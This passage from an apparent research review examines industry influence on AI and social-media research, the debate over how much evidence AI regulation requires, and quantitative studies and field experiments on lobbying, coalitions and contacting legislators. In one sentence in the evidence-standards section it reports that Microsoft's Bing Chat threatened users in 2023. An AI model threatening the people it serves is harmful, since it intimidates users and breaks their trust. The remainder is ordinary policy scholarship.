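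A later study, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), measured how common industry ties are in 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49 percent, at least one author had recently worked for, taken money from or collaborated with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Only 20 percent of the papers disclosed such a tie anywhere in the text. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had one.

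The ties were also common in research on why people share false headlines and rare in research on how platforms spread content. This fits the suspicion that company support draws researchers' attention towards users' behaviour and away from the product, though Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot prove it. A tie does not make a finding wrong, and they define ties broadly enough to include having written a paper with a Microsoft employee.

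Both papers mainly concern social media. AI companies are even closer to the research, because they employ many of the leading scientists. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2023. They also found that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent article on AI policy, including a vice-president of Meta, had company affiliations that the article did not list. A note was later added to the article saying that some affiliations were missing, without naming them.

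Disclosure rules should cover research funding from AI safety advocates and foundations as well as from companies. A donor who funds only researchers who already expect AI to cause a catastrophe could tilt the evidence just as a company can, without telling anyone what to write.

### How much evidence a rule should need

The article with the missing affiliations, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, was led by Rishi Bommasani and argued that "highly committal" policies should rest on strong evidence of risk. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, has gone further. He wants lawmakers to keep to existing regulation until they understand how much more risk AI poses than ordinary computer systems. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he said California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members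 of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties.

Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Developers hold much of it and choose what to release. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

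Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits a food company. Process rules govern how developers do their work, as a requirement for nutrition labels does. Not knowing the risks can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules produce information. The paper lists 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025, before the California and New York transparency laws, Casper and colleagues judged that the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety.

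A legal duty to keep records matters because companies otherwise have a reason not to write dangers down. Lawyers warn engineers that an email about a design flaw may be shown to a jury. If the law requires a written risk assessment, a company can no longer protect itself by leaving dangers unrecorded.

The standard of evidence for a rule should depend on how much the rule costs. Suppose an AI accident would cost $10 billion. A reporting duty that costs developers $10 million a year pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of the accident by 0.1 percentage points. A power to block releases that costs them $1 billion a year has to lower it by 10 percentage points. A legislator might reasonably accept the reporting duty on an informed guess but demand much stronger evidence for the power to block releases.

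There is still a serious case for strict standards of evidence. AI threatens the income of many established groups, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists teachers, doctors, lawyers, financial services and media companies among those that could try to sway a central regulator. If evidence were required, a lawyers' association would have to show that AI legal advice harms clients before it could get the advice banned. Dickinson's worry that large companies will shape their own rules applies especially to rules made in haste, because lawmakers who know how little they understand turn to those companies for expertise. Even Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who want far more scrutiny of the industry, think policies that threaten its profits should follow clear evidence of harm and a lack of good alternatives.

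Process rules can also harm developers, because producing fifteen reports is a burden and the information in them may lead to lawsuits or stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that stricter laws would follow only if the information persuaded lawmakers to pass them. The first point is weaker for a small developer that made no such promise.

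They are less convincing when they compare recent statements about AI with a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress opposing action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The wording is similar, but an honest sceptic and a company hiding its own research would both use it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on oil and tobacco more carefully, using them to show why openness matters early without assuming that AI companies share those industries' motives. It also argues that evidence includes modelling, simulation and historical comparison as well as harms that have already happened.

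The two sides agree about process rules more than their slogans suggest, because someone who demands strong evidence before "highly committal" policy can still accept a duty to report incidents. They differ most over whether a prediction can ever justify a measure as costly as blocking a release. A company that calls for more evidence but opposes the reports that would supply it has a much harder position to defend.

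### Tactics and responses

Researchers have tested few of the responses they propose, and the tests that exist come mostly from outside AI.

| Company tactic | Proposed response | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying and private meetings | Binding rules on officials' contact with companies, and public records of it | Governments have used such rules for tobacco; no test for AI in these studies |
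| Hiring officials, or placing staff in government | Codes of conduct and declarations of interest | No test in these studies |
| Technical and legal arguments to agencies | Well-documented comments with data and proposed wording | Partly: former regulators say they value data, but Love found that most cited comments changed nothing in the rule |
| "Regulation stifles innovation" and similar arguments | Public campaigns with a competing argument | Partly, on climate: strong evidence of effects on opinion, weaker on voting |
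| Funding favourable research | Disclosure of funding and other ties | Yes, and voluntary disclosure works badly: Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that most ties went unreported. They propose penalties, which remain untested |
| Withholding data and internal findings | Legal access for independent researchers | The EU has begun to require it for online platforms; results are not yet clear |
| Demanding more evidence before any rule | Process rules that produce evidence | Several governments have adopted some; Casper and colleagues counted adoptions, not effects |
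| Ignoring or straining existing laws | Lawsuits and independent audits | No test in these studies |
| Retaliation against critics, as some AI non-profits describe the subpoenas they received | Legal protection for whistleblowers | Some governments have adopted it; no measure of its effect in these studies |

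## Studies of many lobbying fights: money, conflict and coalitions

A tactic that worked in one campaign may have worked by luck, and journalists tend to write about the most scandalous campaigns. Some political scientists have therefore sampled many lobbying fights and counted who won. The largest such study, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), followed 98 US policy issues for four years and found that the richer side won only about half the time. If money bought results as simply as Olson's and Stigler's theories suggest, the richer side should have won far more often.

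### Ninety-eight issues and 214 sides

Baumgartner and colleagues drew organisations at random from lobbyists' reports to Congress, with the busiest ones most likely to be chosen. They asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last issue he or she had dealt with. Their answers included famous fights, such as the one over President Clinton's trade deal with China, but also a dispute about what Medicaid should pay social workers who treat patients in nursing homes. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and tracked each issue through two Congresses.

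They sorted the participants into "sides", each made up of everyone who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they worked together. An AI safety group and a parents' group that both opposed a pre-emption bill would be on the same side even if they had never spoken. The 98 issues had 214 sides and 2,221 participants, about 40 percent of whom were government officials pushing for an outcome themselves.

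For each side, the team added up lobbying spending, campaign contributions, members, assets and the number of former officials employed. Individual organisations had very unequal resources, but opposing sides as a whole were much closer. The average business reported spending about $1 million on lobbying, while the average citizen group (one that promotes a cause unconnected with its members' jobs) reported about $178,000.

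For example, drug companies opposed a proposal to let manufacturers make cheap generic AIDS drugs for Africa. Their trade association was one of the richest lobbies in Washington, while one of its opponents, ACT UP, had no lobbyists and said it had no paid staff. But ACT UP had many allies and the trade association had few, so the two sides were much more evenly matched than the two organisations. Congress dropped the proposal from a trade bill, and President Clinton then put it into effect by executive order.

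### What the money bought

The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52 percent of the 64 issues where Baumgartner and colleagues could compare spending. The side that gave more in campaign contributions won on 47 percent. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than five percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

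It may still be risky for a side to stop spending. Suppose two industries each spend $50 million on opposite sides of ten bills, and each wins five. Spending has no relation to winning here, because both sides always spend the same amount. But if one industry stopped, it might lose all ten. Baumgartner and colleagues found a milder version of this. When one side had a lot of resources, the other usually did too, because groups with money join a fight when they see that a rival might win it.

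One side had a big advantage in resources on only 19 issues. The richer side wanted a change on 12 of them and got one on five, or 42 percent, about the same rate of change as on contested issues in general. It defended existing policy on the other seven and succeeded on six. Money may therefore help more in blocking laws than in passing them, but seven cases are too few to be sure.

Money looked more useful once the team accounted for other influences, such as allies in government. They compared a side at the 20th percentile of wealth relative to its opponents with one at the 80th. For sides seeking change, the estimated chance of success after two years rose from 17 to 32 percent. For sides defending existing policy, it rose from 76 to 94 percent. After four years, the effect was weaker for defenders and had vanished for those seeking change. Having more money may therefore help a side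 speed up or delay change more reliably than it helps secure a lasting result.

These estimates matter more to AI safety advocates than the even record of wins and losses, because some of their fights are probably among the lopsided ones. Companies account for most of the AI lobbyists in the count Moore reported. But those companies do not all want the same thing, and the study supports comparing the sides on a particular bill instead of whole industries.

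Baumgartner and colleagues also thought that money predicted little because rich groups often worked with poor ones. In a later paper by members of the team, *Advocates and Interest Representation in Policy Debates*, Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues (2010) sorted the organisations on 177 of the sides by type. A single type, such as business or citizen groups, dominated 80 percent of these sides, and the other 20 percent were a real mixture. Both findings can be true, because a large oil company and several small ones on the same side differ in wealth but are the same type of group. But alliances between very different groups were less common than the book's examples suggest.

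The lobbying reports also left out the cost of getting citizens to contact Congress, and super PACs did not exist until 2010. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) lists charitable giving, secretly funded political spending and the mobilisation of employees as other channels that researchers have studied less. A threat to spend millions against a legislator at the next election might work very differently from the lobbying of 1999.

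### The advantage of existing law

After four years, policy had not changed on 58 of the 98 issues. It had changed modestly on 13 and significantly on 27. Defending existing policy was one of the best single predictors of winning.

The main reason is that Congress has too little time. More than 40 percent of the sides had trouble getting anyone to pay attention to their issue, which helps those who don't want a new law. A bill also has to get through committees and party leaders in both chambers, and opponents can stop it at any of these steps. The officials who control those steps often helped to write the existing policy. Defenders of that policy can also use simpler arguments, and may only have to say that a proposal could cost more than its supporters expect or have unforeseen effects.

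Rich groups can lose half of the new fights and remain far ahead, because existing law also contains the results of earlier ones. Baumgartner told Pacific Standard, in *K Street and the Status Quo*, that if the wealthy "really wanted something, they probably already have it". At the time, for example, banks made student loans for a fee while the federal government guaranteed repayment, and they kept this arrangement as long as Congress left it alone.

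Advocates who want a federal law on frontier models must get it through every step of the legislative process, while industry opponents can win by delay. The positions are reversed for existing state safety laws, because industry opponents who want to override them need Congress to act. Money may therefore go further in defending an existing law than in seeking a new one, although a law that does little may not be worth defending.

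A president's support can outweigh this advantage. Baumgartner and colleagues estimate that defenders of existing policy had an 88 percent chance of keeping it for two years if the administration wasn't pushing for change, and a 29 percent chance if it was. Groups that wanted change had a 24 percent chance of getting it, which fell to 6 percent if the administration opposed them. The president's position made about three times as much difference as money did for defenders, but only slightly more than money did for groups seeking change. Some of this may be because presidents choose fights they expect to win, but advocates would still be wise to find out what the White House wants before they spend much on lobbying Congress.

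The same power makes a new rule fragile. Unions spent years asking for rules to prevent injuries from heavy or repetitive work. The Clinton administration issued them only after the November 2000 election, and Congress revoked them a few months later, before they took effect. A limit on waste sites at mines, also from the Clinton years, ended when President Bush's officials took over. Being existing law does little to protect a rule if companies have not yet begun to comply and the next administration dislikes it. This is a reason for advocates to press for early deadlines, so that companies have paid for audits or reporting systems before a less friendly government takes office.

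Policy changed on 40 of the issues, and on 27 of those the change was significant. Baumgartner and colleagues argue that legislators who have made time for a problem have little reason to make only a small adjustment. Their figures don't compare the success of ambitious and modest proposals, so they don't show that an ambitious AI bill has a better chance than a modest one. But a modest bill has to compete for the same scarce time as an ambitious one, so being modest won't by itself get it a hearing.

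On most of the issues (62), lobbying began before the two-year period in which the team started watching and continued after it. The number of issues with some change rose from 30 after two years to 40 after four. In a reply to the book, the Progressive Policy Institute suggested that the success rate might have passed 50 percent if the team had watched for longer. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues have since returned to the same issues in a conference paper, *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, to ask whether the winners are still winning and whether business has gained on citizen groups. The paper's abstract gives no results.

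### Business with and without opponents

In *Assessing business advantage in Washington lobbying*, Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues (2015) used the 98 issues to compare how often business got its way against different opponents. They counted unions among the citizen interests. The success rates below come from two reports on the research, The Hill's *How influential is business in Washington?* and Penn State's *Businesses don't always get what they want*.

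| Situation | Business succeeded | Citizen interests succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Facing each other, after two years | 24% | 56% |
| Facing each other, after four years | about 40% | about 40% |
| Facing no opponent, after four years | 89% | 33% |

The two sides faced each other in only 25 contests, so about four contests account for the citizen groups' lead after two years and the loss of that lead after four. They lost it because the president changed. In a summary for Good Authority, members of the team list policies on which the Bush administration gave business coalitions what they wanted, including the injury rules, the mine waste rules and the estate tax. Citizen groups kept wins on less well-known issues, such as limits on chlorine byproducts in drinking water and clearer disclosure of mortgage costs.

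The gap between business and citizen groups was widest when they faced no opposition. Business was unopposed on nine issues and succeeded on eight. One of these issues was funding for Army helicopters, which no group had a reason to fight. Officials usually ignored unopposed citizen groups, such as those that wanted changes in criminal justice.

Business may have been unopposed on these issues because its requests were harmless, so the 89 percent figure doesn't show how often it would win if advocates stayed out of its other fights. The finding still fits Austen-Smith and Wright's argument that a small lobby can matter by answering a larger one. An AI company's request for an exemption deep in a long bill might pass because no one has read it. A group with three employees can read bills and tell a friendly senator what is in them, even if it can't afford an advertisement.

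A large company can pursue twenty requests at once, while a small citizen group has to put its staff on the biggest fight and leave the other nineteen requests unopposed. According to members of the team, this is how business can lose the most visible fights and still come out ahead overall.

### The case that the rich do win

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans about a proposed policy change, and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. They then compared the outcomes with the views of middle-income Americans and those near the top of the income scale, and with the positions of powerful interest groups.

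Gilens and Page found that the government adopted a policy change about 18 percent of the time when one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45 percent of the time when four in five did. The positions of interest groups made a similar difference. After accounting for the views of affluent people and the positions of interest groups, they found that the views of the average citizen had almost no effect.

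Critics replied that middle-income and affluent people mostly want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about nine questions in ten. When they disagreed, the affluent won 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent, too small an advantage to call oligarchy. Gilens and Page had already noted that average citizens often get their way because they agree with the affluent, but thought that citizens who win only by coincidence have little real power. Because the two groups so rarely disagree, it is hard to separate their influence using these data.

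Gilens and Page compared policy outcomes with people's opinions, while Baumgartner and colleagues compared them with each side's resources, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. A senator might share affluent voters' views because he is rich himself and meets people like them every day. Their opinions would then predict his votes even if nobody had lobbied him.

The two studies also counted interest groups differently, though both relied on *Fortune* magazine's lists of the most powerful lobbies. Gilens and Page subtracted the number of groups against a proposal from the number in favour. Baumgartner and colleagues counted the groups on each side and found no link between that number and winning. On 17 of their issues, powerful groups opposed each other, so a side with one as an ally often had another as an opponent. Both results would follow if powerful lobbies have an advantage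 when united and reach a stalemate when divided.

Findings about who has power can also depend on which issues a study samples. Pollsters ask about proposals that the public may have heard of, but lobbyists also work on many that it hasn't. In *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons*, Baumgartner and Leech (2001) studied 137 issues and found that the busiest 5 percent attracted more than 45 percent of the lobbying, while the quieter half attracted less than 3 percent. A sample of famous issues and a sample of obscure ones can therefore lead to different conclusions. Neither sample includes proposals that nobody made because they seemed hopeless, so if companies can keep a strict AI law from ever reaching a legislator's desk, the data will miss their success.

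### Europe, where business lost more often

The European Union makes laws under different rules. Its executive, the European Commission, writes the proposals, and the national governments and usually the European Parliament must agree to them. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, studied 70 proposals from 2008 to 2010. Commission officials described 112 disputed points and the positions that 1,043 companies and groups had taken on them.

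The officials placed every position on a scale from 0 to 100. They also placed the final law and the "reversion point", which is what would have happened without a new law. A group succeeded if the law ended up closer to its wishes than the reversion point was:

success = (distance from the group's position to the reversion point) − (distance from its position to the final law)

In a dispute over noise from car tyres, tyre and car makers wanted no tightening of the limits, which put them at 0, the same as the reversion point. Environmental groups wanted the strictest limit, at 100. The final law was at about 75. The environmental groups started 100 points from their goal and ended 25 points from it, so they scored 75. The manufacturers started at their goal and ended 75 points from it, so they scored −75.

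Across all the disputes, citizen groups scored 25 on average and business scored −2. In a summary for a general audience, Dür and colleagues counted wins and losses using a cut-off of five points either way, and reported that 65 percent of citizen groups won and 12 percent lost. For business, 39 percent won and 44 percent lost.

Business did worst when groups disagreed most. It scored about −9 and citizen groups 28 when their positions were far apart, compared with about 10 and 16 when their positions were close. The researchers, like Schattschneider and Culpepper, explain this by arguing that companies do better when a few insiders settle a matter quietly. Consistent with this, business did as well as citizen groups on laws that only required consulting the Parliament, and much worse on those that needed its agreement.

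Part of the result is arithmetic, because groups that want nearly the same thing must get nearly the same score. Business therefore can't fall far behind when there is little conflict. But the arithmetic doesn't determine who wins when positions are far apart, and in those cases citizen groups usually won.

The comparison still makes citizen groups look more successful than they are in some ways. The sample started with laws the Commission had already proposed, and the Commission rarely proposes a law it expects to fail. Most of these laws added regulation, which citizen groups tend to want and business tends not to. About 36 percent of the business positions were at the reversion point (the outcome if no law passed), where the best possible score was zero, but Dür and colleagues found the same pattern when they left such cases out. They also mostly limited the sample to proposals mentioned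 by at least two of five major newspapers or news services, so the quietest fights, where business should do best, are largely missing. The scores also measure whether each side got what it wanted, not whether it caused the outcome.

For AI safety advocates, the European findings suggest that it matters who writes the first draft. In Washington, advocates usually have to persuade a busy Congress to take up a safety rule, whereas in Brussels, once the Commission has proposed one, companies have to stop a process already under way. Companies that fail to stop it can still try to weaken the rule when officials settle the details.

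In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied that later stage in American agencies, using almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. Most of the rules had attracted little public attention. The researchers recorded whether each commenter wanted more or less regulation than the draft contained, and whether the final rule moved that way. Agencies moved towards what business commenters wanted but not, in general, towards what others wanted. The effect was stronger when business submitted a larger share of the comments.

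This isn't necessarily regulatory capture, since a factory owner may know that a draft rule requires a machine that doesn't exist, and an official who corrects the rule is doing his job. But Culpepper's theory does predict the contrast with the loud legislative fights in Europe.

### Do diverse coalitions win more?

Schattschneider advised the weaker side to bring in more people, but numbers alone seem to help little. Baumgartner and colleagues found no significant link between the size of a side and its success. In the European data, each extra group on a side was associated with a score about one point lower, though this result disappeared in some versions of the analysis. Groups may recruit more allies when they are in trouble, which would make large coalitions look weaker than they are.

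A different kind of ally may help more than another ally of the same kind. Business won nine of the 11 American issues on which it opposed unions, but only nine of the 16 on which it opposed citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations. The numbers are small and the issues differed, so this is only weak evidence.

Geoffrey Lorenz found stronger evidence in *Prioritized Interests* (2020). He collected interest groups' positions on thousands of bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. Committees were more likely to consider a bill if its supporters came from many different industries and causes. The number of supporters and their campaign contributions did not have the same effect. Lorenz argues that a committee chairman can't study every bill, and one with varied supporters looks more likely to pass. Varied support is useful because so many proposals fail for lack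 of attention, but a bill that gets a committee hearing is still far from becoming law.

Variety can also hurt a coalition. In *When Diversity Works* (2019), Wiebke Marie Junk compared lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in five European countries. Coalitions that combined business with other groups were more likely to succeed than coalitions of similar members on issues that got a lot of attention, but less likely on issues that got little. Politicians care about broad support when voters are watching. Otherwise, getting a bank and a charity to agree on a text may take more effort than it is worth.

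Studies of agency rules reach similar conclusions but put more emphasis on agreement among groups. *Lobbying Coalitions and Government Policy Change* (David Nelson and Susan Webb Yackee, 2012) found that agencies were more likely to change a rule when the groups lobbying them sent the same message, and that larger coalitions had more influence. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Maraam Dwidar, 2022) used software to find wording from coalitions' comments in the final rules, and found that coalitions with a greater variety of organisations got more of their wording adopted. Coalition size seems to help with agency rules, unlike in the larger studies of legislation, perhaps because agency officials must read the comments while legislators can ignore a bill.

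These studies suggest using different alliances for different tasks. Support from churches, unions and some companies should help a campaign to get an audit bill onto a committee's agenda, or through a vote that newspapers are covering. A dispute over how an agency defines a "safety incident" may go better with a few expert groups that can agree on wording within a week.

### Popular causes and borrowed allies

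All of these studies face the difficulty that popular causes attract varied allies. Suppose that of 200 bills, half are popular and pass 30 percent of the time, and half are unpopular and pass 10 percent of the time. Diverse coalitions form behind 60 of the popular bills and 20 of the unpopular ones, but have no effect on whether they pass. Of the 80 bills with a diverse coalition, 20 pass, or 25 percent. Of the 120 without one, 20 also pass, or about 17 percent. A researcher who couldn't measure popularity would think that diversity had raised the chance of success by half.

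Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing bills on similar subjects or with similar public support, but they can't measure everything that makes a cause attractive. Field experiments avoid the problem by randomly assigning which lawmakers hear from whom, but they test much smaller efforts than a national coalition.

Even a broad, well-funded coalition can fail. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes a campaign to abolish a 3 percent federal tax on phone bills, which dated from the Spanish-American War. Telephone companies paid for the campaign and recruited consumer groups and Mexican-American organisations, whose members paid high long-distance bills. The coalition included nearly 100 groups and a former White House lawyer, and it faced no organised opposition. Only two members of the House voted against the bill. But Senate leaders had other priorities,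 the session ended, and by the next Congress the budget surplus that would have covered the lost revenue had gone. Partial success came six years later, through the courts.

The telephone companies did understand why they needed partners. One member of the campaign told the researchers that it had to put a "human face" on the issue, and that the partnership couldn't be "transparently thin". But thin partnerships sometimes work. Dür and colleagues found a few supposed citizen groups in Europe made up entirely or mostly of big businesses, and in two cases the officials dealing with them hadn't known. Advocates' coalitions should face the same test. If a safety coalition lists forty groups but one donor funds most of them, a legislator can fairly count it as fewer than forty.

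Even honest partners can ask for something in return for their support. A union might want limits on automation in exchange for supporting audits, and a company might want an exemption for its own products. If the coalition accepts every request, the bill gains new opponents. If it keeps only what nobody objects to, the bill may only promise to study audits instead of requiring them. Few of the statistical studies measure this loss well, because a group that weakens its demand and then gets it appears to have won.

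The safest alliances are probably those with one narrow goal. Drug companies and AIDS activists usually fought over prices and patents, but they joined to ask Congress for money to buy medicine for patients without adequate insurance. Each company contributed $5,000 and each activist group $500. Congress provided the funding, and neither side had to change its mind about patents. Environmentalists and car makers formed a Baptist-and-bootlegger alliance with a sound scientific case. Both wanted less sulphur in petrol because a scientific report had found that cleaner fuel would cut pollution more than redesigned engines would. The oil refiners lost, and the permitted amount of sulphur fell by 90 percent.

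Groups can agree even more easily on opposing something. Among the 98 issues, the defenders of existing policy almost always formed a single side, while groups that wanted change split into rival camps on 22 issues. An alliance against federal pre-emption of state AI laws can therefore include people who would never agree on a federal law to replace them. If Congress asks those allies what they want instead, they will have to bargain with each other.

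## Field experiments on lawmakers: what access, contact and information achieve

Lobbyists choose whom to visit, so comparing the legislators they visit with those they don't is an unreliable way to measure their influence. Suppose an AI company visits 50 legislators, 40 of whom already oppose an audit bill, and doesn't visit another 50, of whom 20 oppose it. Even if the visits change nobody's mind, a researcher who compared the two groups would find 80 percent opposition among the visited legislators and 40 percent among the rest, and might conclude that the company had doubled opposition to the bill.

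The same error can also make lobbying look less effective than it is. For example, a safety group might visit only doubtful legislators and raise support among them from 20 to 40 percent. If 60 percent of the legislators it did not visit were supporters from the start, the visits will look useless or even harmful.

A field experiment avoids both errors because researchers choose at random which lawmakers get the visit, call or email. The lawmakers who get it and those who don't will then be similar on average in party, ideology and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If the two groups later behave differently by more than chance would explain, the contact caused the difference.

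### Donors and meetings

In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal American group with about 3.5 million members, wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed the offices of 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party, who had not yet cosponsored the bill (formally put their names to it), and asked for meetings. In each district, about a dozen of the group's members who had donated to political campaigns were willing to attend. The emails described these people as "local campaign donors" to 64 randomly chosen offices and as "local constituents" to the other 127.

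Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, compared whom the two groups got to see.

| Most senior person at the meeting | "Constituents" | "Donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone in the office | 43.3% | 48.4% |

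The word "donors" barely changed the chance of getting a meeting, but it made the member or chief of staff more likely to attend. Eight of the 64 offices that saw the word sent one of them, compared with three of the 127 that didn't. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The gap for members of Congress alone is less certain.

This was a very mild treatment, since the emails didn't say that the donors had given to that particular representative. Kalla and Broockman think that someone who hands over a large cheque in person would get at least as much attention, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also couldn't tell whether the offices were hoping for money or assumed that donors were better informed and cared more.

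We can learn little from the experiment about what the meetings achieved. Nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, the same proportion in each group, and the House never voted on it. Officials also don't always treat donors better. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez used public records requests to local governments in five states and found no evidence that donors had an advantage. But the law requires officials to answer records requests, so this result may not apply to meetings, which members of Congress can decline.

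A safety group with donors among its supporters could copy CREDO Action's email for free, but it would be using the same advantage it complains its opponents have. Those opponents also have more and larger donors to mention.

### Calls and emails from constituents

Most advocates have more supporters than donors, and supporters can write to or call legislators. Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, tested this with a campaign for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. He reports in *Ask the expert* (Bergan, 2023) that emails asking state legislators to support the bill raised their support on critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points. The state's lower house has 400 members, each with only a few thousand constituents, so an email may influence a legislator there more than it would in Congress.

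A second experiment used telephone calls. In 2011 a coalition in Michigan wanted a law requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm called constituents, described the bill, and asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it. The firm immediately connected those who agreed. Bergan and Rick Cole had randomly assigned legislators to receive about 22, 33 or 65 calls, or none. Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill on the final vote (Bergan 2015, *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*).

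The number of calls had no detectable effect. This helps groups with little money, because 22 calls seem to have done as much as 65, and a rich opponent would gain little by paying for hundreds. In *Experiments in Advocacy*, a review for education campaigners, Magee (2020) also concludes that small numbers of people can make a big difference. But Bergan expects calls to matter less on well-known or partisan issues. Few voters had heard of the Michigan bill, and the parties had no firm positions on it.

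Who makes the call also matters. Alan Yan found in 2020 that a call from an interest group's own employee did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, though there was some evidence that constituents' calls did. Large volumes of easily sent messages may even do harm. A survey of state legislators, *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, found that receiving more messages did not affect how legislators responded to prominent issues and made them less responsive on less prominent ones.

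Legislators also discount people who disagree with them. Bergan and two colleagues showed elected local officials an invented email about the minimum wage and asked what they thought of its writer. Officials who disagreed with the email rated the writer as less informed, less sincere and less typical of the community. When the writer summarised and cited a study, officials rated the writer as understanding the issue better, and their other ratings didn't fall. The experiment measured opinions of an imaginary constituent, so it doesn't show that a citation changes votes, but adding one takes only ten minutes.

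Advocates can also survey constituents and share the results with legislators. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson asked 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a 2008 special session, and gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. They reported in 2011 that those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wished. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, pointed out that legislators may have told each other what they had learned. If so, the comparison group wasn't fully uninformed, which makes the size of the effect hard to estimate.

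In a later, more discouraging experiment, Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, found that most state legislators did not care to learn what the public thought. A safety group that pays for a district poll should therefore deliver the result in person. The poll also has to show that the district supports the group's position, since a legislator who learns that voters oppose it might vote against it.

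### The same facts from a lobbyist and from a staffer

In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested whether legislators become more supportive of a bill when a lobbyist gives them facts about it. They ran four experiments with three real lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, and found no evidence in any of them that the lobbyist had increased support.

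The first experiment involved 81 of the 99 members of a Southern state's lower house. The lobbyist was a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature and knew many of its members. He briefed legislators face to face on four bills drawn at random from 16 that would help veterans, and met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list. A member of the legislature's staff gave other legislators the same kind of briefing. The outcome was whether a legislator cosponsored the bill.

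In a simple comparison, the staffer's briefings raised support by more than ten percentage points. But by chance he was assigned a disproportionate share of the briefings on two popular bills, and adjusting for this cut the estimate to about four points. The veteran's briefings had no detectable effect. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators can learn from policy information but are cautious when a lobbyist provides it.

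The contrast comes from only one veteran and one staffer, so the staffer may have been better at explaining bills. Still, the result agrees with earlier work. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes briefing roughly 75 Southern legislators on behalf of a caucus, a group of members with a shared interest. The briefings made them more likely to cosponsor the bills covered, and the effect spread to legislators who shared an office with them.

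The other three experiments were weaker tests because they measured support by whether legislators posted it on Twitter, and a legislator might well be persuaded by a report without tweeting about it. In a Northern state, a private college's lobbyist sent legislators a one-page report on student aid and building grants and asked them to post their support. He did this with 210 legislators and repeated it the next year with 206. The president of a colleges' association then tried a similar email on 196. Very few legislators posted anything, with or without the report, and in the last experiment nobody did.

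These results suggest that industry lobbyists have less power than one would expect from their fees, but also that advocates may achieve little by giving lawmakers fact sheets. Advocates could instead brief the people legislators already trust, such as the staff of a legislature's nonpartisan research office. An hour with them may achieve more than an hour with a senator, though nobody has compared the two.

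### Emails about AI

One field experiment has dealt with AI policy itself. In late 2021 Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who run an AI governance lab at Purdue University, worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators, nearly all of those in the United States. The emails invited them to a webinar on AI that December.

The emails came in six versions, which combined three kinds of content with two themes. Each legislator got a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or only basic background about the think tank with a link to its website. The theme was either economic and international competition or ethics and social effects. One story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

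The researchers recorded whether anyone clicked through to the further material, registered for the webinar or attended it. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that, compared with the plain background, expert information raised this engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. The gap between the two is too small to show that stories work better. Schiff and Schiff (2024) say in a summary for a general audience, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, that the result surprised them because people who work on AI policy put so much weight on technical expertise.

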